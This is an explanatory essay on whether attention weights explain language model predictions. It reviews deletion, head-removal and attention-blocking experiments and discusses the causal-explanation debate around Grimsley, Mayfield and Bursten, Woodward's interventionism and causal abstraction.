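Half of Serrano and Smith's models were hierarchical: one attention layer combines the words of each sentence into a sentence vector, and a final layer combines the sentence vectors. The rest were flat, with one attention layer over all the words. They also varied how much context each hidden state could include before the final attention layer. Some models had a recurrent network that runs over the whole sequence, some mixed in only the two nearest neighbours on each side, and some had no such encoder. This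 made 24 models, six for each dataset.

To delete a set of items *D*, they set its attention weights to zero and scaled up the others so that they again summed to one:

$$\alpha'_j = \frac{\alpha_j}{1 - \sum_{i \in D} \alpha_i} \quad \text{for every } j \text{ not in } D$$

They then recomputed the output. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training. But rescaling also increases the weights of the remaining tokens. In the earlier example, "a dull film", the head's output was (1.39, 0.67). Deleting "dull" raises the weight of "a" from 0.09 to 0.27 and the weight of "film" from 0.24 to 0.73, so the output becomes (4.15, 0). The second entry disappears, as expected, but the first triples, although "dull" had contributed nothing to it.

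### Deleting the top item

The clearest result in favour of attention as an explanation comes from Serrano and Smith's first test. They deleted either the item with the most attention or a random item from the same text, and used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far each deletion moved the output probabilities. Deleting the top item had the larger effect in the vast majority of texts. The exceptions were mostly texts where the two items had nearly equal attention weights.

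But even when the top item had 0.4 more attention than the random one, deleting either one often had almost the same effect. The table shows how often deleting the top item changed the predicted label when deleting the random item did not. It covers the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, where each item is a sentence.

| Dataset | Classes | Words per text | Sentences per text | Only the top sentence changes the label |
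|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 104 | 6.2 | 8.7% |
| IMDB | 10 | 395 | 16.2 | 12.2% |
| Amazon | 5 | 73 | 4.3 | 7.6% |
| Yelp | 5 | 125 | 7.0 | 8.9% |

On Yahoo Answers, the reverse happened in only 1.3% of texts, so the top sentence was much more likely to be decisive. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither deletion changed the label. The model would therefore usually give the same label without the most highlighted sentence, even if a reader took that sentence to be the reason for the label.

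### How many deletions change the label?

A label may depend on several items together, so Serrano and Smith also deleted items one at a time until the label changed. A good ranking should put the decisive items first, so that few deletions are enough to change the label. They compared four orders: random, by attention weight, by gradient, and by the product of gradient and attention weight. The gradient measures how fast the probability of the predicted label rises as an item's attention weight increases.

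The attention order usually needed fewer deletions than the random order but often many more than the gradient order. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, texts where the gradient order needed fewer deletions outnumbered texts where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ordering by the product of attention and gradient was often slightly better still.

However, the test gives the gradient an advantage because the gradient has a sign. A sentence can receive a lot of attention while pushing the model towards a different label, in which case deleting it makes the original label more secure. In this invented example, a model rates a review as positive. Support is positive when a sentence favours that label and negative when it favours the other.

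| Sentence | Attention weight | Support for "positive" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plot is thin. | 0.45 | −1.0 | −0.45 |
| The acting is superb. | 0.35 | 3.0 | 1.05 |
| I saw it on Sunday. | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 0.70, so the label is "positive". Deleting "The acting is superb", which has the highest gradient, changes the label at once. The first two deletions in order of attention don't change it. But "The plot is thin" does influence the output, so an attention map that highlights it is correct in that respect. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their tests define importance strictly, by the label the model chose, and that influence on any label would be a reasonable alternative.

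They also report in their appendix that, in 14 of the 24 models, deleting only the item with the highest attention changed the label more often than deleting only the item with the highest gradient. The gradient's advantage therefore comes mainly from texts that need several deletions.

The results depended heavily on the encoder. Flat models with recurrent encoders often kept their label until most of the words were deleted, while models that mixed in only neighbouring words changed it after far fewer deletions. Models without an encoder changed their label after few deletions, and attention generally did as well as the gradient or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's finding that attention agrees better with other measures when each hidden state represents a single word. The flat models without an encoder had clearer attention maps but were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate than those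 with a recurrent one.

### Why a deletion can mislead

Deleting an important item may change nothing if other items provide the same evidence. Serrano and Smith give the example of a sports question in which several sentences each reveal the topic. Deleting any one of them leaves enough evidence for the label, so single deletions would make them all seem unimportant. Only deleting them together shows that the model relied on them. Testing every subset is impractical because a text of *n* items has 2<sup>*n*</sup> of them, so Serrano and Smith compared a few deletion orders instead of searching for the smallest decisive set.

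Deletion can also put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. The network was trained on the range of vectors that its own attention produces, so its response to other vectors may reveal little about how it normally works. Rescaling only partly solves this. Once 99% of the original attention has been deleted, rescaling makes every remaining weight a hundred times its normal size. If the label changes at that point, the cause may be the loss of decisive evidence or the extreme weight on what is left. Labels often change late, which is therefore good evidence that the most highlighted words were not individually necessary, but weak evidence that the model relied on the words deleted last.

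### Removing whole attention heads

Serrano and Smith did not test transformers, and they warned that models with many heads might behave differently. Early work on transformers mostly removed entire heads. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) replaced a head's output with zeros and measured how well the model then performed on a test set. They used an English-French translation model with 16 heads per layer and a BERT model trained to judge how two sentences relate.

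Only eight of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder made a statistically significant difference when removed alone, and in four of those cases the translations improved. When Michel and colleagues removed heads together from across the whole model, starting with those that seemed least important, the translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance dropped sharply. Removing heads one at a time can therefore understate how much a model depends on them collectively.

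Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, went further and removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English-Russian model. The translations lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to human translations. But they kept training the encoder as they removed heads, so the remaining heads could learn to do what the removed heads had done. The heads that remained longest had recognisable roles, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object.

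Theoretical work has since offered reasons for this redundancy. In a simplified mathematical model, *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) finds that roughly one head per hidden feature of the data is enough and the rest can be removed. Real heads are less separable, and *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites recent evidence that a head's effect can depend on the context and on the other heads. Replacing a head's output with zeros can also put the model in an unusual state. Kadem and Zheng describe a milder alternative that uses the head's average output over a dataset instead.

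*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test on a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model has 1,920 heads, some of which concentrate attention on a few earlier sentences in the reasoning. Bogdan and colleagues removed these "receiver" heads and, for comparison, other heads from the same layers. On 32 mathematics problems, the intact model was right 64% of the time. Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Removing 512 receiver heads cut accuracy to 28%, while removing 512 other heads cut it to 37%. Heads with concentrated attention therefore seem to matter somewhat more, but the difference showed up clearly only when more than a quarter of all heads were removed.

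Head-removal experiments don't directly test an attention map, because removing a head removes both its attention weights and its value vectors, and the results are averaged over many texts. The results help in choosing which heads to display, but they don't show whether the highlighted words explain a particular output.

### Adding attention

Researchers can also raise attention weights and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Dangal and Shakya did this in a July 2026 preprint, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, using four decoder models: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), OPT-1.3B, and versions of LLaMA 3.2 with about 1 and 3 billion parameters. Average attention in such models falls steeply with distance. In GPT-2, a token 50 positions back gets about 90% less attention than a token 5 positions back. Dangal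 and Shakya tested the idea that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) help carry information across that distance. If they do this through the attention they receive, increasing that attention should improve the model's use of context.

The intervention adds a constant *δ* to the score of every function token before the softmax, in all layers and heads. If function tokens hold a share *s* of a position's attention, their new share in that head is

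$$s' = \frac{e^{\delta} s}{1 + (e^{\delta} - 1)s}$$

With the largest value tested, *δ* = 2, a share of 20% would become 65%. Dangal and Shakya report a relative rise of 16% to 24% in average attention at function tokens, for example from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT. This is much smaller than the formula would suggest. The starting values are close to the averages for all tokens at that distance in the preprint's first experiment, so the measurement may have included other tokens. If so, the intervention was stronger than reported.

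No model showed the expected overall improvement. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA did not benefit significantly. OPT improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse beyond 40, for an overall effect of about zero. The larger LLaMA got worse by up to 5 points, but this result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes the computation but does not drive it, and that function tokens contribute through the information in their hidden states.

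The experiment shows only that giving all function tokens more attention in every head does not help these models. The original weights may still have been important, since a model may already give these tokens about the right amount of attention. The preprint defines "degradation" only as the fall in attention with distance and gives no separate formula for the behavioural effect in this experiment, so it is unclear what the percentage points measure.

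Another experiment tested how well the models retrieved a fact from earlier in the text. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT ranked the correct name above three distractors in 84% of trials, and the smaller LLaMA did so in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya present this as evidence that the fall in attention does not predict retrieval, but attention falls less steeply in OPT, so OPT should do better if attention does matter. Their view is better supported by the finding that both models retrieved facts better at longer distances, where average attention is lower, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

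The study has other limits. It tested only base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, on English texts of at most 512 tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. Dangal and Shakya checked the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. The work grew out of a student project and has not been peer reviewed. The study gives reason to doubt average attention as a measure of importance, but it is too limited to settle the matter for larger models.

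### Blocking attention in larger models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 block attention to chosen tokens instead of removing whole heads. The most telling result for attention maps comes from *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026), which searched for an artificial input vector that makes a model reproduce a chosen text. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, these texts averaged more than 1,400 tokens. Placing the vector before a normal prompt damaged the model's performance on other tasks. The vector also attracted 20% to 60% of the attention in the intermediate layers, so an attention map would make it look like the obvious cause of the damage.

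The map would correctly identify the vector but not the layers where it did the damage. Blocking attention to the vector in the early layers restored the model's abilities, while blocking it in the late layers, where the vector received the most attention, had little effect. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the concentrated attention was a symptom. Their test is unusually convincing because blocking attention repaired the model, whereas simply disrupting the computation should have made performance worse. However, the vector is nothing like an ordinary word, so the result shows that attention and influence can differ in a modern model but doesn't establish how often they do.

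Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to trace how sentences in a chain of reasoning depend on each other. They used 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences each, to ten difficult mathematics problems. For each sentence, they prevented all later tokens from attending to it, in every layer and head. They kept the later text the same and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed.

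In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first calculates 20, then checks this by another method and gets 19. It then attributes the discrepancy to leading zeros, which do not count. The blocking test linked the sentence proposing the check with the sentence stating the new answer, and linked that sentence with the later question about why the answers differ. These links are plausible to a reader, but they may not be faithful to the model's computation.

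Bogdan and colleagues recognised that blocking might push the model into unfamiliar states, so they compared it with resampling, which avoids this problem because the model produces all the text normally. In resampling, the model continues 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it. Comparing continuations that contain the sentence with those where the model wrote something different shows how the sentence affects what follows. The correlation between the two methods was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions but averaged only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because resampling includes indirect effects through the sentences in between and is itself noisy. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 is weak support for reading the blocking results as a map of the model's reasoning.

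The attention weights did about as well in a related comparison. The attention a sentence received from the receiver heads correlated at 0.22 with its effect on later sentences, measured by resampling. This suggests that attention from selected heads contains some information about influence, but too little to explain individual steps.

Another method is to delete the text of a reasoning step. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues removed one step at a time in four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and recorded how the probability of each later step changed. By their measure of faithfulness, deletion beat Bogdan and colleagues' blocking method on all five datasets. On school mathematics problems, the largest improvement was 15% to 30%, depending on the model. The measure also perturbs the steps, so it may favour a method that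 scores steps by deleting them. Deleting a step can also make a solution unnatural, for example if it still mentions a discrepancy that no longer appears in the text. *Thought Branches* (2025), a follow-up to Bogdan and colleagues' work, argues that interpreting a model's reasoning requires resampling.

### What a deletion test can establish

If deleting an item changes the output, that is evidence that the output depended on the item, provided the deletion did no other damage. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how to check this. The study measured how much more readily models adopt an answer when a reference text contains it, then blocked the attention through which they read that answer. If the block removed only the influence of the reference, it could cancel at most the whole difference. In one case its effect was 3.41 times the difference, so the block must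 have disrupted something else. As a control, the study also blocked a matching amount of randomly chosen attention, since a large effect may otherwise show only that the model is fragile. The tests covered seven models, but the two largest, with 70 billion parameters each, needed too much memory.

A deletion that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because other items may carry the same evidence. But it is evidence that the model did not need the deleted item to produce its output. Many people probably take an attention map to show which items the model needed, and Serrano and Smith's results show that the model often did not need the most highlighted sentence.

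Deletion also cannot separate the effect of an item's attention weight from the effect of its content, because setting the weight to zero removes both. A large effect shows that the model used the content at that position, but it does not show that the weight measures how much that content mattered. Testing this requires changing the weight while keeping the content available, as Dangal and Shakya did.

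Deletion tests can still make attention weights more useful. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) used the measured effects of deleting tokens to learn how much to rely on each head. The resulting weighted combination of attention weights identified influential tokens about as well as methods that need many deletions for every text, with much less computation. Averaging the heads equally is unreliable, as earlier work had found. Attention weights therefore contain information about influence, but extracting it took evidence from outside the attention map. Weaknesses in the deletion tests used for training also carry over to the learned combination.

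Because the softmax makes attention weights sum to one, even a well-controlled deletion that lowers one weight must raise another. It is therefore doubtful whether any such change can be "surgical" in the sense that Grimsley and colleagues require, with the other relevant variables held fixed.

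## The philosophical argument of Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten

The experiments with swapped and deleted attention weights assume that changing a weight and recording the output can show whether attention explains a prediction. Grimsley and colleagues question this assumption. Their 2020 paper contains no experiments of its own. Instead, it re-examines the studies by Jain and Wallace and by Serrano and Smith in the light of a philosophical theory of causal explanation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

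1. People who present attention weights as the reason for an output are offering a causal explanation.
2. A causal explanation needs evidence from surgical interventions, which change one variable while holding other relevant variables fixed.
3. Nobody can change attention weights surgically, because they belong to a larger system that includes the network's earlier layers.
4. Attention weights alone therefore cannot causally explain a model's output.
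5. Researchers should look for non-causal explanations instead.

Much depends on what "surgical" means, and Grimsley and colleagues seem to use a stricter meaning than the theory they rely on.

### Woodward's account of causal explanation

The theory is the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, which is closely related to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal diagrams. On this account, one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second. An explanation has to show how the outcome would have differed if the factors it cites had been different, which Woodward calls answering "a what-if-things-had-been-different question".

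Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two examples of what "the right way" rules out. Barometer readings go together with storms because air pressure affects both. Setting the barometer's needle by hand doesn't change the weather, so the reading does not cause the storm. But if the person looks up the air pressure first and sets the needle to match, the reading will still go together with storms and will wrongly appear to cause them. In the second example, patients given a drug that does nothing recover faster because they expect it to work, so giving the drug affects their recovery without the drug itself having any effect. A surgical intervention excludes both problems, so that any change in the outcome comes only through the variable under test.

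Grimsley and colleagues present this as one theory among several. Logical theories treat an explanation as an argument, such as one that derives an event from a law of nature. In functional theories, the quality of an explanation depends on what it does for the person who asks, such as answering a particular question or producing a sense of understanding. Grimsley and colleagues complain that researchers who call their language models explainable rarely say which kind of explanation they mean. This criticism is fair in the case of attention maps, which people often describe in causal terms but judge by whether they look sensible.

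### Two diagrams

Grimsley and colleagues illustrate surgical intervention with two diagrams, in which an arrow means that one variable affects another. In the first, A affects both B and C, and B also affects C. They say a researcher must hold B fixed to explain the relationship between A and C. Otherwise, a change in A would also affect C through B.

The second diagram has five variables, D to H, and D can affect H only through some of the others. If a researcher holds these intermediate variables fixed, changing D has no effect on H, but if they are allowed to vary, the intervention does not count as surgical. Grimsley and colleagues conclude that no surgical intervention can explain the relationship between D and H. They see clear implications for neural networks, which can have hundreds of millions of interdependent parameters.

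### From the diagrams to attention

Grimsley and colleagues first conclude that Woodward's account suits the 2019 experiments, because the researchers in both studies changed measurable quantities, recorded the outputs for many texts, and reasoned about what would have happened under different attention weights.

Grimsley and colleagues then raise two problems. One concerns maps that look wrong, such as the alternative map for the film review, which highlights "was" instead of "waste". They point out that a causal relationship can be real even if people find it baffling, so an odd map is not necessarily false. This is correct, and it matches the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. But the swap is evidence about what the output depended on, regardless of which map looks better.

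The second problem, which matters more to their argument, is that the experiments manipulated only one part of the system that needs explaining. The attention layer in these models comes last and works on the results of many earlier calculations. Grimsley and colleagues reason that if very different attention weights can leave the output unchanged, more than attention must be at work in the model, so the system to be explained includes the earlier layers too. They add that changing selected weights does not change the output smoothly, especially in classification.

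The remark about smoothness is weak. Woodward's conditions do not require smooth changes, and a light switch can be a cause even though it has only two positions. In Jain and Wallace's models, the predicted probability does change smoothly with the attention weights, and only the label changes abruptly, when the probability crosses a threshold.

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten state their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. At their most cautious, they say that attention weights "alone" cannot serve as causal explanations. Elsewhere, they write that researchers cannot intervene surgically on attention systems at all, and that the "deep" structure of modern language models "is exactly what prevents causal explanation from manipulation of their parts". This last claim would rule out far more than attention maps, including any causal explanation based on changing a network's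 hidden states.

### Do the experiments meet Woodward's conditions?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward lists four conditions for an intervention *I* on a variable *X* with respect to an outcome *Y*:

- **M1:** *I* alone determines the value of *X*, so that *X* no longer depends on its usual causes.
- **M2:** *I* does not affect *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*.
- **M3:** *I* does not itself result from something that affects *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*.
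- **M4:** *I* leaves the other causes of *Y* unchanged, except those on the path from *I* through *X* to *Y*.

In Jain and Wallace's test, *X* is the full set of attention weights for a text and *Y* is the output. The experimenters' program replaces the weights the model computed, which satisfies M1. It changes nothing else, which satisfies M2. The hidden states keep their values, as M4 requires. Their weighted sum changes, but M4 allows this because the sum lies on the path from the weights to the output.

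Read literally, M3 rules out Jain and Wallace's search, because the search chose its weights by looking at how the text's hidden states affect the output, and the hidden states also influence the output directly. But M3 is meant to prevent confounding, as when a doctor gives a new drug only to the healthiest patients. The attention experiments compare two runs on the same text with the same hidden states, so there is no confounding. A given set of weights produces the same output whether it came from a search, a random shuffle or someone typing in numbers. The search does affect how typical the results are, which was Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint.

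The same reasoning applies to a transformer. Overwriting one head's attention weights changes the hidden states and attention weights in later layers, but these all lie on the path to the output. It does not affect the other heads in the same layer.

A single attention weight is more difficult than the full set, because the weights have to sum to one. The earlier three-word example with similar hidden states shows the problem. The words had scores of −4.4, −4.6 and −4.8 and weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Suppose a researcher lowers the first word's weight by 0.1:

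| What happens to the 0.1 | Weighted sum of scores | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| No change (original weights) | −4.46 | 0.0114 |
| It goes to the second word | −4.48 | 0.0112 |
| It goes to the third word | −4.50 | 0.0110 |
| It disappears, so the weights sum to 0.9 | −4.02 | 0.0176 |

Only the last row changes one weight without changing the others, so it is the only surgical intervention on that weight. But the softmax never produces weights that sum to 0.9, and the result points in the opposite direction from the other two changes, which transfer attention between words. So "the effect of this word's attention weight" has no definite meaning unless we specify where the attention would otherwise go. Grimsley and colleagues do not make this argument, but it supports a narrow version of their claim about surgical interventions.

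### Total and direct effects

M4 explains why Grimsley and colleagues reach a different conclusion. They require all non-target variables to stay unchanged, whereas Woodward exempts mediators, the variables through which the effect travels. He requires a researcher to hold mediators fixed only when testing for a direct effect.

Suppose that raising *X* by 1 lowers *Y* by 6 directly, but also raises a mediator *Z* by 2, and that each unit of *Z* adds 3 to *Y*. The two routes cancel, so the total effect of *X* on *Y* is zero. The direct effect of −6 appears only if the researcher also intervenes to keep *Z* constant. Both results are correct answers to different what-if questions.

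In the first diagram, holding B fixed isolates the direct effect of A on C. In the second, D has no direct effect on H but may have a total effect, which a researcher can test by changing D and letting the other variables respond. Similarly, flipping a light switch explains why a lamp came on, even though the switch affects the lamp only through the current.

Whether an effect counts as direct also depends on how much detail a description includes. Eberhardt explains in *Direct Cause* that Woodward defines a direct cause relative to a chosen set of variables. If *x* affects *y* and *y* affects *z*, *x* is an indirect cause of *z*, but it becomes a direct cause if the description omits *y*. If only direct effects could explain anything, good explanations of a network would become bad ones when the network was described in more detail.

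The layers before attention are not mediators, because they come earlier in the calculation and Jain and Wallace held their outputs fixed. Attention can still be a cause of the model's output even though these layers also help determine it. In Eberhardt's example, the fuel level makes no difference to whether a car with a dead battery starts, yet fuel is still a cause of starting because it matters when the battery is charged. Shuffling the attention weights likewise changed the output little for many texts but a lot for those about patients with diabetes. For Woodward, a variable is a cause if some intervention on it changes the outcome in the circumstances under study. If an intervention changes nothing for a particular text, that result is still causal knowledge about the text.

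The cautious version of the conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. An explanation should show what would have happened if things had been different, and an attention map does not contain enough information to show this. The two three-word texts in the earlier example had the same attention weights, but the same shift of attention barely changed one output and greatly changed the other. A reader who sees only the weights cannot tell which would happen. The missing information is in the hidden states and the output layer, so a causal explanation that combines these with the attention weights remains possible.

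### Unnatural states

Part of the complaint may be about unnatural states. Grimsley and colleagues treat Wiegreffe and Pinter as agreeing with them, because Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to separating the attention layer from the rest of the model. But their point was that perhaps no trained model would ever compute such weights. That objection concerns what we can learn from the experiment about normal operation, not whether the intervention is surgical, since a surgical intervention can still produce a state that never occurs in practice.

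Woodward's account allows for such states. The Moon's gravity causes the tides, although there may be no physically possible way to change it without also affecting the tides in another way. Moving the Moon would probably take another massive object, which would also pull on the oceans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward holds that the causal claim still stands because Newton's theory lets us calculate what would happen. A neural network is an easier case, since running the program with the new values gives the exact answer.

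An intervention often can't be surgical and also produce natural states. The softmax can produce almost any set of positive weights that sum to one, so many swapped weights are possible on their own. But they may never occur together with the hidden states of a particular text, and M1 requires separating the weights from those states. Wiegreffe and Pinter's second model avoids this problem because its attention weights match its own hidden states, but training it changes every part of the network, which is much less surgical than the swap.

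A compromise is to influence the attention weights without fully replacing them. Eberhardt calls interventions "softer" when they influence a variable but leave its usual causes in place, and notes that Woodward's definition does not cover such interventions. Dangal and Shakya intervened in this way by adding a constant to some of the scores before the softmax, so the weights still depended on the text. A small change keeps the model closer to its normal operation, but it tests only small departures from the weights the model computed.

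### Does cutting out attention change the system?

Grimsley and colleagues' best reply is that these experiments alter the model they were meant to explain. In the trained model, the attention weights depend on the hidden states. When an experimenter supplies the weights, they no longer do, so the results may not apply to the original model.

As a general objection, this would count against every surgical intervention, since each one removes a variable from the influence of its usual causes. Eberhardt gives the example of a heart disease trial that randomly assigns people to drink wine or not. Outside the trial, income and social status may affect who drinks wine. The trial deliberately breaks that link so that it can reveal the effect of the wine itself. Grimsley and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who exempts attention from Woodward's account must explain how a neural network differs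 from other systems of interacting quantities. One possible difference is that training adapts the network's parts to each other. But the formula in the output layer stays the same when someone overwrites the attention weights, whereas cells or people may adapt to an intervention.

The reply is stronger when it concerns the question a user asks. Someone who reads an attention map usually wants to know why a word mattered, and so what would have happened with a different word. Changing the word alters both the hidden states and the attention weights, but an experimenter can still separate their effects by combining hidden states from one run with attention weights from the other. In this invented example, a review contains either "dull" or "odd", and the output is the weighted sum of the words' scores, with negative values favouring a negative label.

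| Attention weights from the run with | Scores from the run with | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| "dull": 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | "dull": 0, −4, −1 | −3.00 |
| "dull": 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | "odd": 0, −1, −0.5 | −0.80 |
| "odd": 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | "dull": 0, −4, −1 | −1.30 |
| "odd": 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | "odd": 0, −1, −0.5 | −0.45 |

Replacing "dull" with "odd" raises the sum by 2.55. Changing only the scores raises it by 2.20, and changing only the attention weights raises it by 1.70. These add up to 3.90, well above the actual increase, because the model multiplies weights by scores. Each change has a definite effect, but no single figure represents attention's share of the total. This partly supports Grimsley and colleagues, since attention's contribution cannot be stated independently of the rest of the model, but it does not show that causal explanation is impossible.

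### Explanations that are not causal

Grimsley and colleagues advise researchers to separate explainability from tracing causes, and they recommend three kinds of non-causal explanation from recent philosophy of science.

A mathematical explanation shows that something must be so, whatever the causes involved. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten give the example of the bridges of Königsberg, where nobody could cross every bridge exactly once in a single walk. A walker who enters an area of land and leaves it uses two bridges, so only the areas where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number. Königsberg had four areas, each with an odd number of bridges. A comparable explanation shows why an encoder without position vectors cannot register word order.

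In a structural-model explanation, a scientific model explains a phenomenon through a "justificatory step", an argument that connects the two. Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom, for example, places the electron on fixed orbits. Electrons do not move this way, but the model accounts for the colours of light that hydrogen emits, and modern quantum theory can show why it works for hydrogen. For a review classifier, the model might be a simple rule that counts positive and negative words. The justificatory step would have to show that the rule reflects what the classifier does, not just that their outputs often agree.

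A minimal-model explanation shows why the differences between systems do not matter. For example, fluids made of very different molecules behave alike near the critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. Renormalisation shows mathematically that most molecular details do not affect this behaviour. Grimsley and colleagues consider this approach especially promising for language models because its mathematics need not correspond neatly to features of the system. The weighted average behind the film-review swap is a small example of such reasoning, because it shows when the differences between two attention maps do not affect the output.

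These explanations are useful, but they mostly don't address why a model produced a particular output. The result about word order applies to every encoder without position vectors, so it cannot explain why one review got a negative label. Grimsley and colleagues do not work out an example of a non-causal explanation of a language model's output. They also concede that most theories of explanation require separate factors that humans can understand, which uninterpretable networks do not provide.

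Addressing their practical concerns also requires causal information. They warn that attention maps can produce "causal fake news", which leads people to try to change a decision through factors that make no difference to it. This is a serious risk, but someone refused a loan needs to know which factors would make a difference, and a non-causal explanation does not usually provide this.

### What Yang and colleagues took from the paper

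The paper has been cited for a claim about models it did not analyse. *Generating Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Transformers in Financial Text Classification* (Yang, Kenny and colleagues, 2020) cites it as research showing that transformers cannot be "perfectly explained from their intrinsic architecture", then cites Brunner and colleagues as strong evidence that self-attention weights are not directly interpretable.

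The sentence is an inaccurate summary of Grimsley and colleagues in several ways. They mention the transformer only as background. The two studies they reinterpret mainly used recurrent classifiers and altered an attention layer just before the output, so their argument about surgery does not cover parallel heads, residual connections or attention repeated over many layers. Their argument is also philosophical, so it does not "show" something about transformers as an experiment or a proof might. Finally, they write about attention weights, whereas "intrinsic architecture" suggests the fixed design.

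Grimsley and colleagues say that attention weights alone give no causal explanation at all, while other kinds of explanation remain available. The word "perfectly" wrongly implies that they consider attention an imperfect explanation. Yang and colleagues could point to the sweeping remarks in Grimsley and colleagues' paper about the "deep" structure of modern language models, which would cover transformers. But those remarks are the least well supported part of the paper, and they too concern only causal explanation.

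Yang and colleagues use the citation to motivate explaining predictions without looking inside the model. They trained transformers to predict from news reports whether a rumoured company merger would go ahead. To explain a prediction, they replaced the most important words in the report with plausible alternatives until the predicted outcome changed. In a simpler example from their paper, a classifier labels "John loved the film" as positive and "John hated the film" as negative. They say such pairs explain the prediction causally.

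This is reasonable on Woodward's account, because changing the word is an intervention and the new label is its total effect. It would be impossible on the strict reading of the second diagram, because a word can influence a transformer's output only through the hidden states, just as D can influence H only through other variables. If this reason ruled out causal explanation from attention, it would also rule out the method that Yang and colleagues propose in its place, and even the claim that deleting a word changed the label.

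### Interventions inside the network

Other philosophers have drawn the opposite lesson from the interventionist approach. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare research on language models with neuroscience, in which researchers intervene on parts of a nervous system to find out how it works. They acknowledge major differences between brains and artificial networks, but they think computer scientists can pursue the same goal of linking particular components and patterns of activity to abilities such as translation or arithmetic. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, uses interventions to investigate the many interacting parts that Grimsley and colleagues consider a reason to give up on causal explanation.

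Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that four familiar philosophical accounts of explanation apply to neural networks as they would to any other scientific phenomenon. In their view, the debate confuses whether an explanation exists with whether people can understand it. Grimsley and colleagues claim that explanation becomes impossible once a causal chain has more variables than a person can follow. If Erasmus and colleagues are right, such a chain may still be an explanation, though not one that helps the person. The disagreement is partly about what "explanation" means, but users of attention maps need something they can understand.

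Causal abstraction, a method that Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed, is meant to meet this need. In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, they observe that a neural network is a closed, deterministic system, so its designers already know every causal relationship between its parts. But the designers lack an account in terms people can use. Causal abstraction tests whether a short, high-level description has the same causal structure as the network.

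Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two numbers and then adds the third to this intermediate sum. For the input (1, 3, 5), the intermediate sum is 4 and the result is 9. For (4, 5, 6), the intermediate sum is 9 and the result is 15. If the intermediate sum of 9 from the second calculation replaces the 4 in the first, the high-level description predicts 9 + 5 = 14.

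The researcher then makes the same replacement inside the network. If a hidden state is supposed to hold the intermediate sum, the researcher replaces its value in the first run with its value from the second. An output of 14 is evidence for the hypothesis. If the output matches the prediction for all pairs of inputs, that hidden state plays the role of the intermediate sum. Geiger and colleagues call this replacement an interchange intervention, and they measure how often the network's output agrees with the prediction.

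Interchange interventions address two of the difficulties with the attention experiments. They set one part of the network and let everything after it respond, so they test total effects without freezing the mediators. The inserted value is also less artificial than a weight found by a search or set to zero, because the network computed it for a real input. The combination of that value with the rest of the network's state may still be new. In the addition example, this is harmless if the hypothesis is true, because the input (4, 5, 5) would also give an intermediate sum of 9 and a third number of 5. If the hypothesis is false, the combination may be one that no input produces.

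The method has a weakness that Geiger and colleagues partly acknowledge. The researcher has to guess which parts of the network correspond to which parts of the description, and the number of possible matches is extremely large. Geiger and colleagues narrow the choice with other tools, such as attribution scores, whose reliability is also in doubt. They can also train a network to follow the high-level description from the start, but this does not help explain an existing model.

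In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) base a more fundamental objection on this freedom. Researchers usually use only simple, linear ways of matching a network's states to the variables in the description, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, almost any network can be matched to any algorithm if the match can be as complicated as needed. They also tested language models with random weights on a task that required completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. The untrained models could not do it, but a sufficiently flexible match made them agree perfectly with an algorithm that could.

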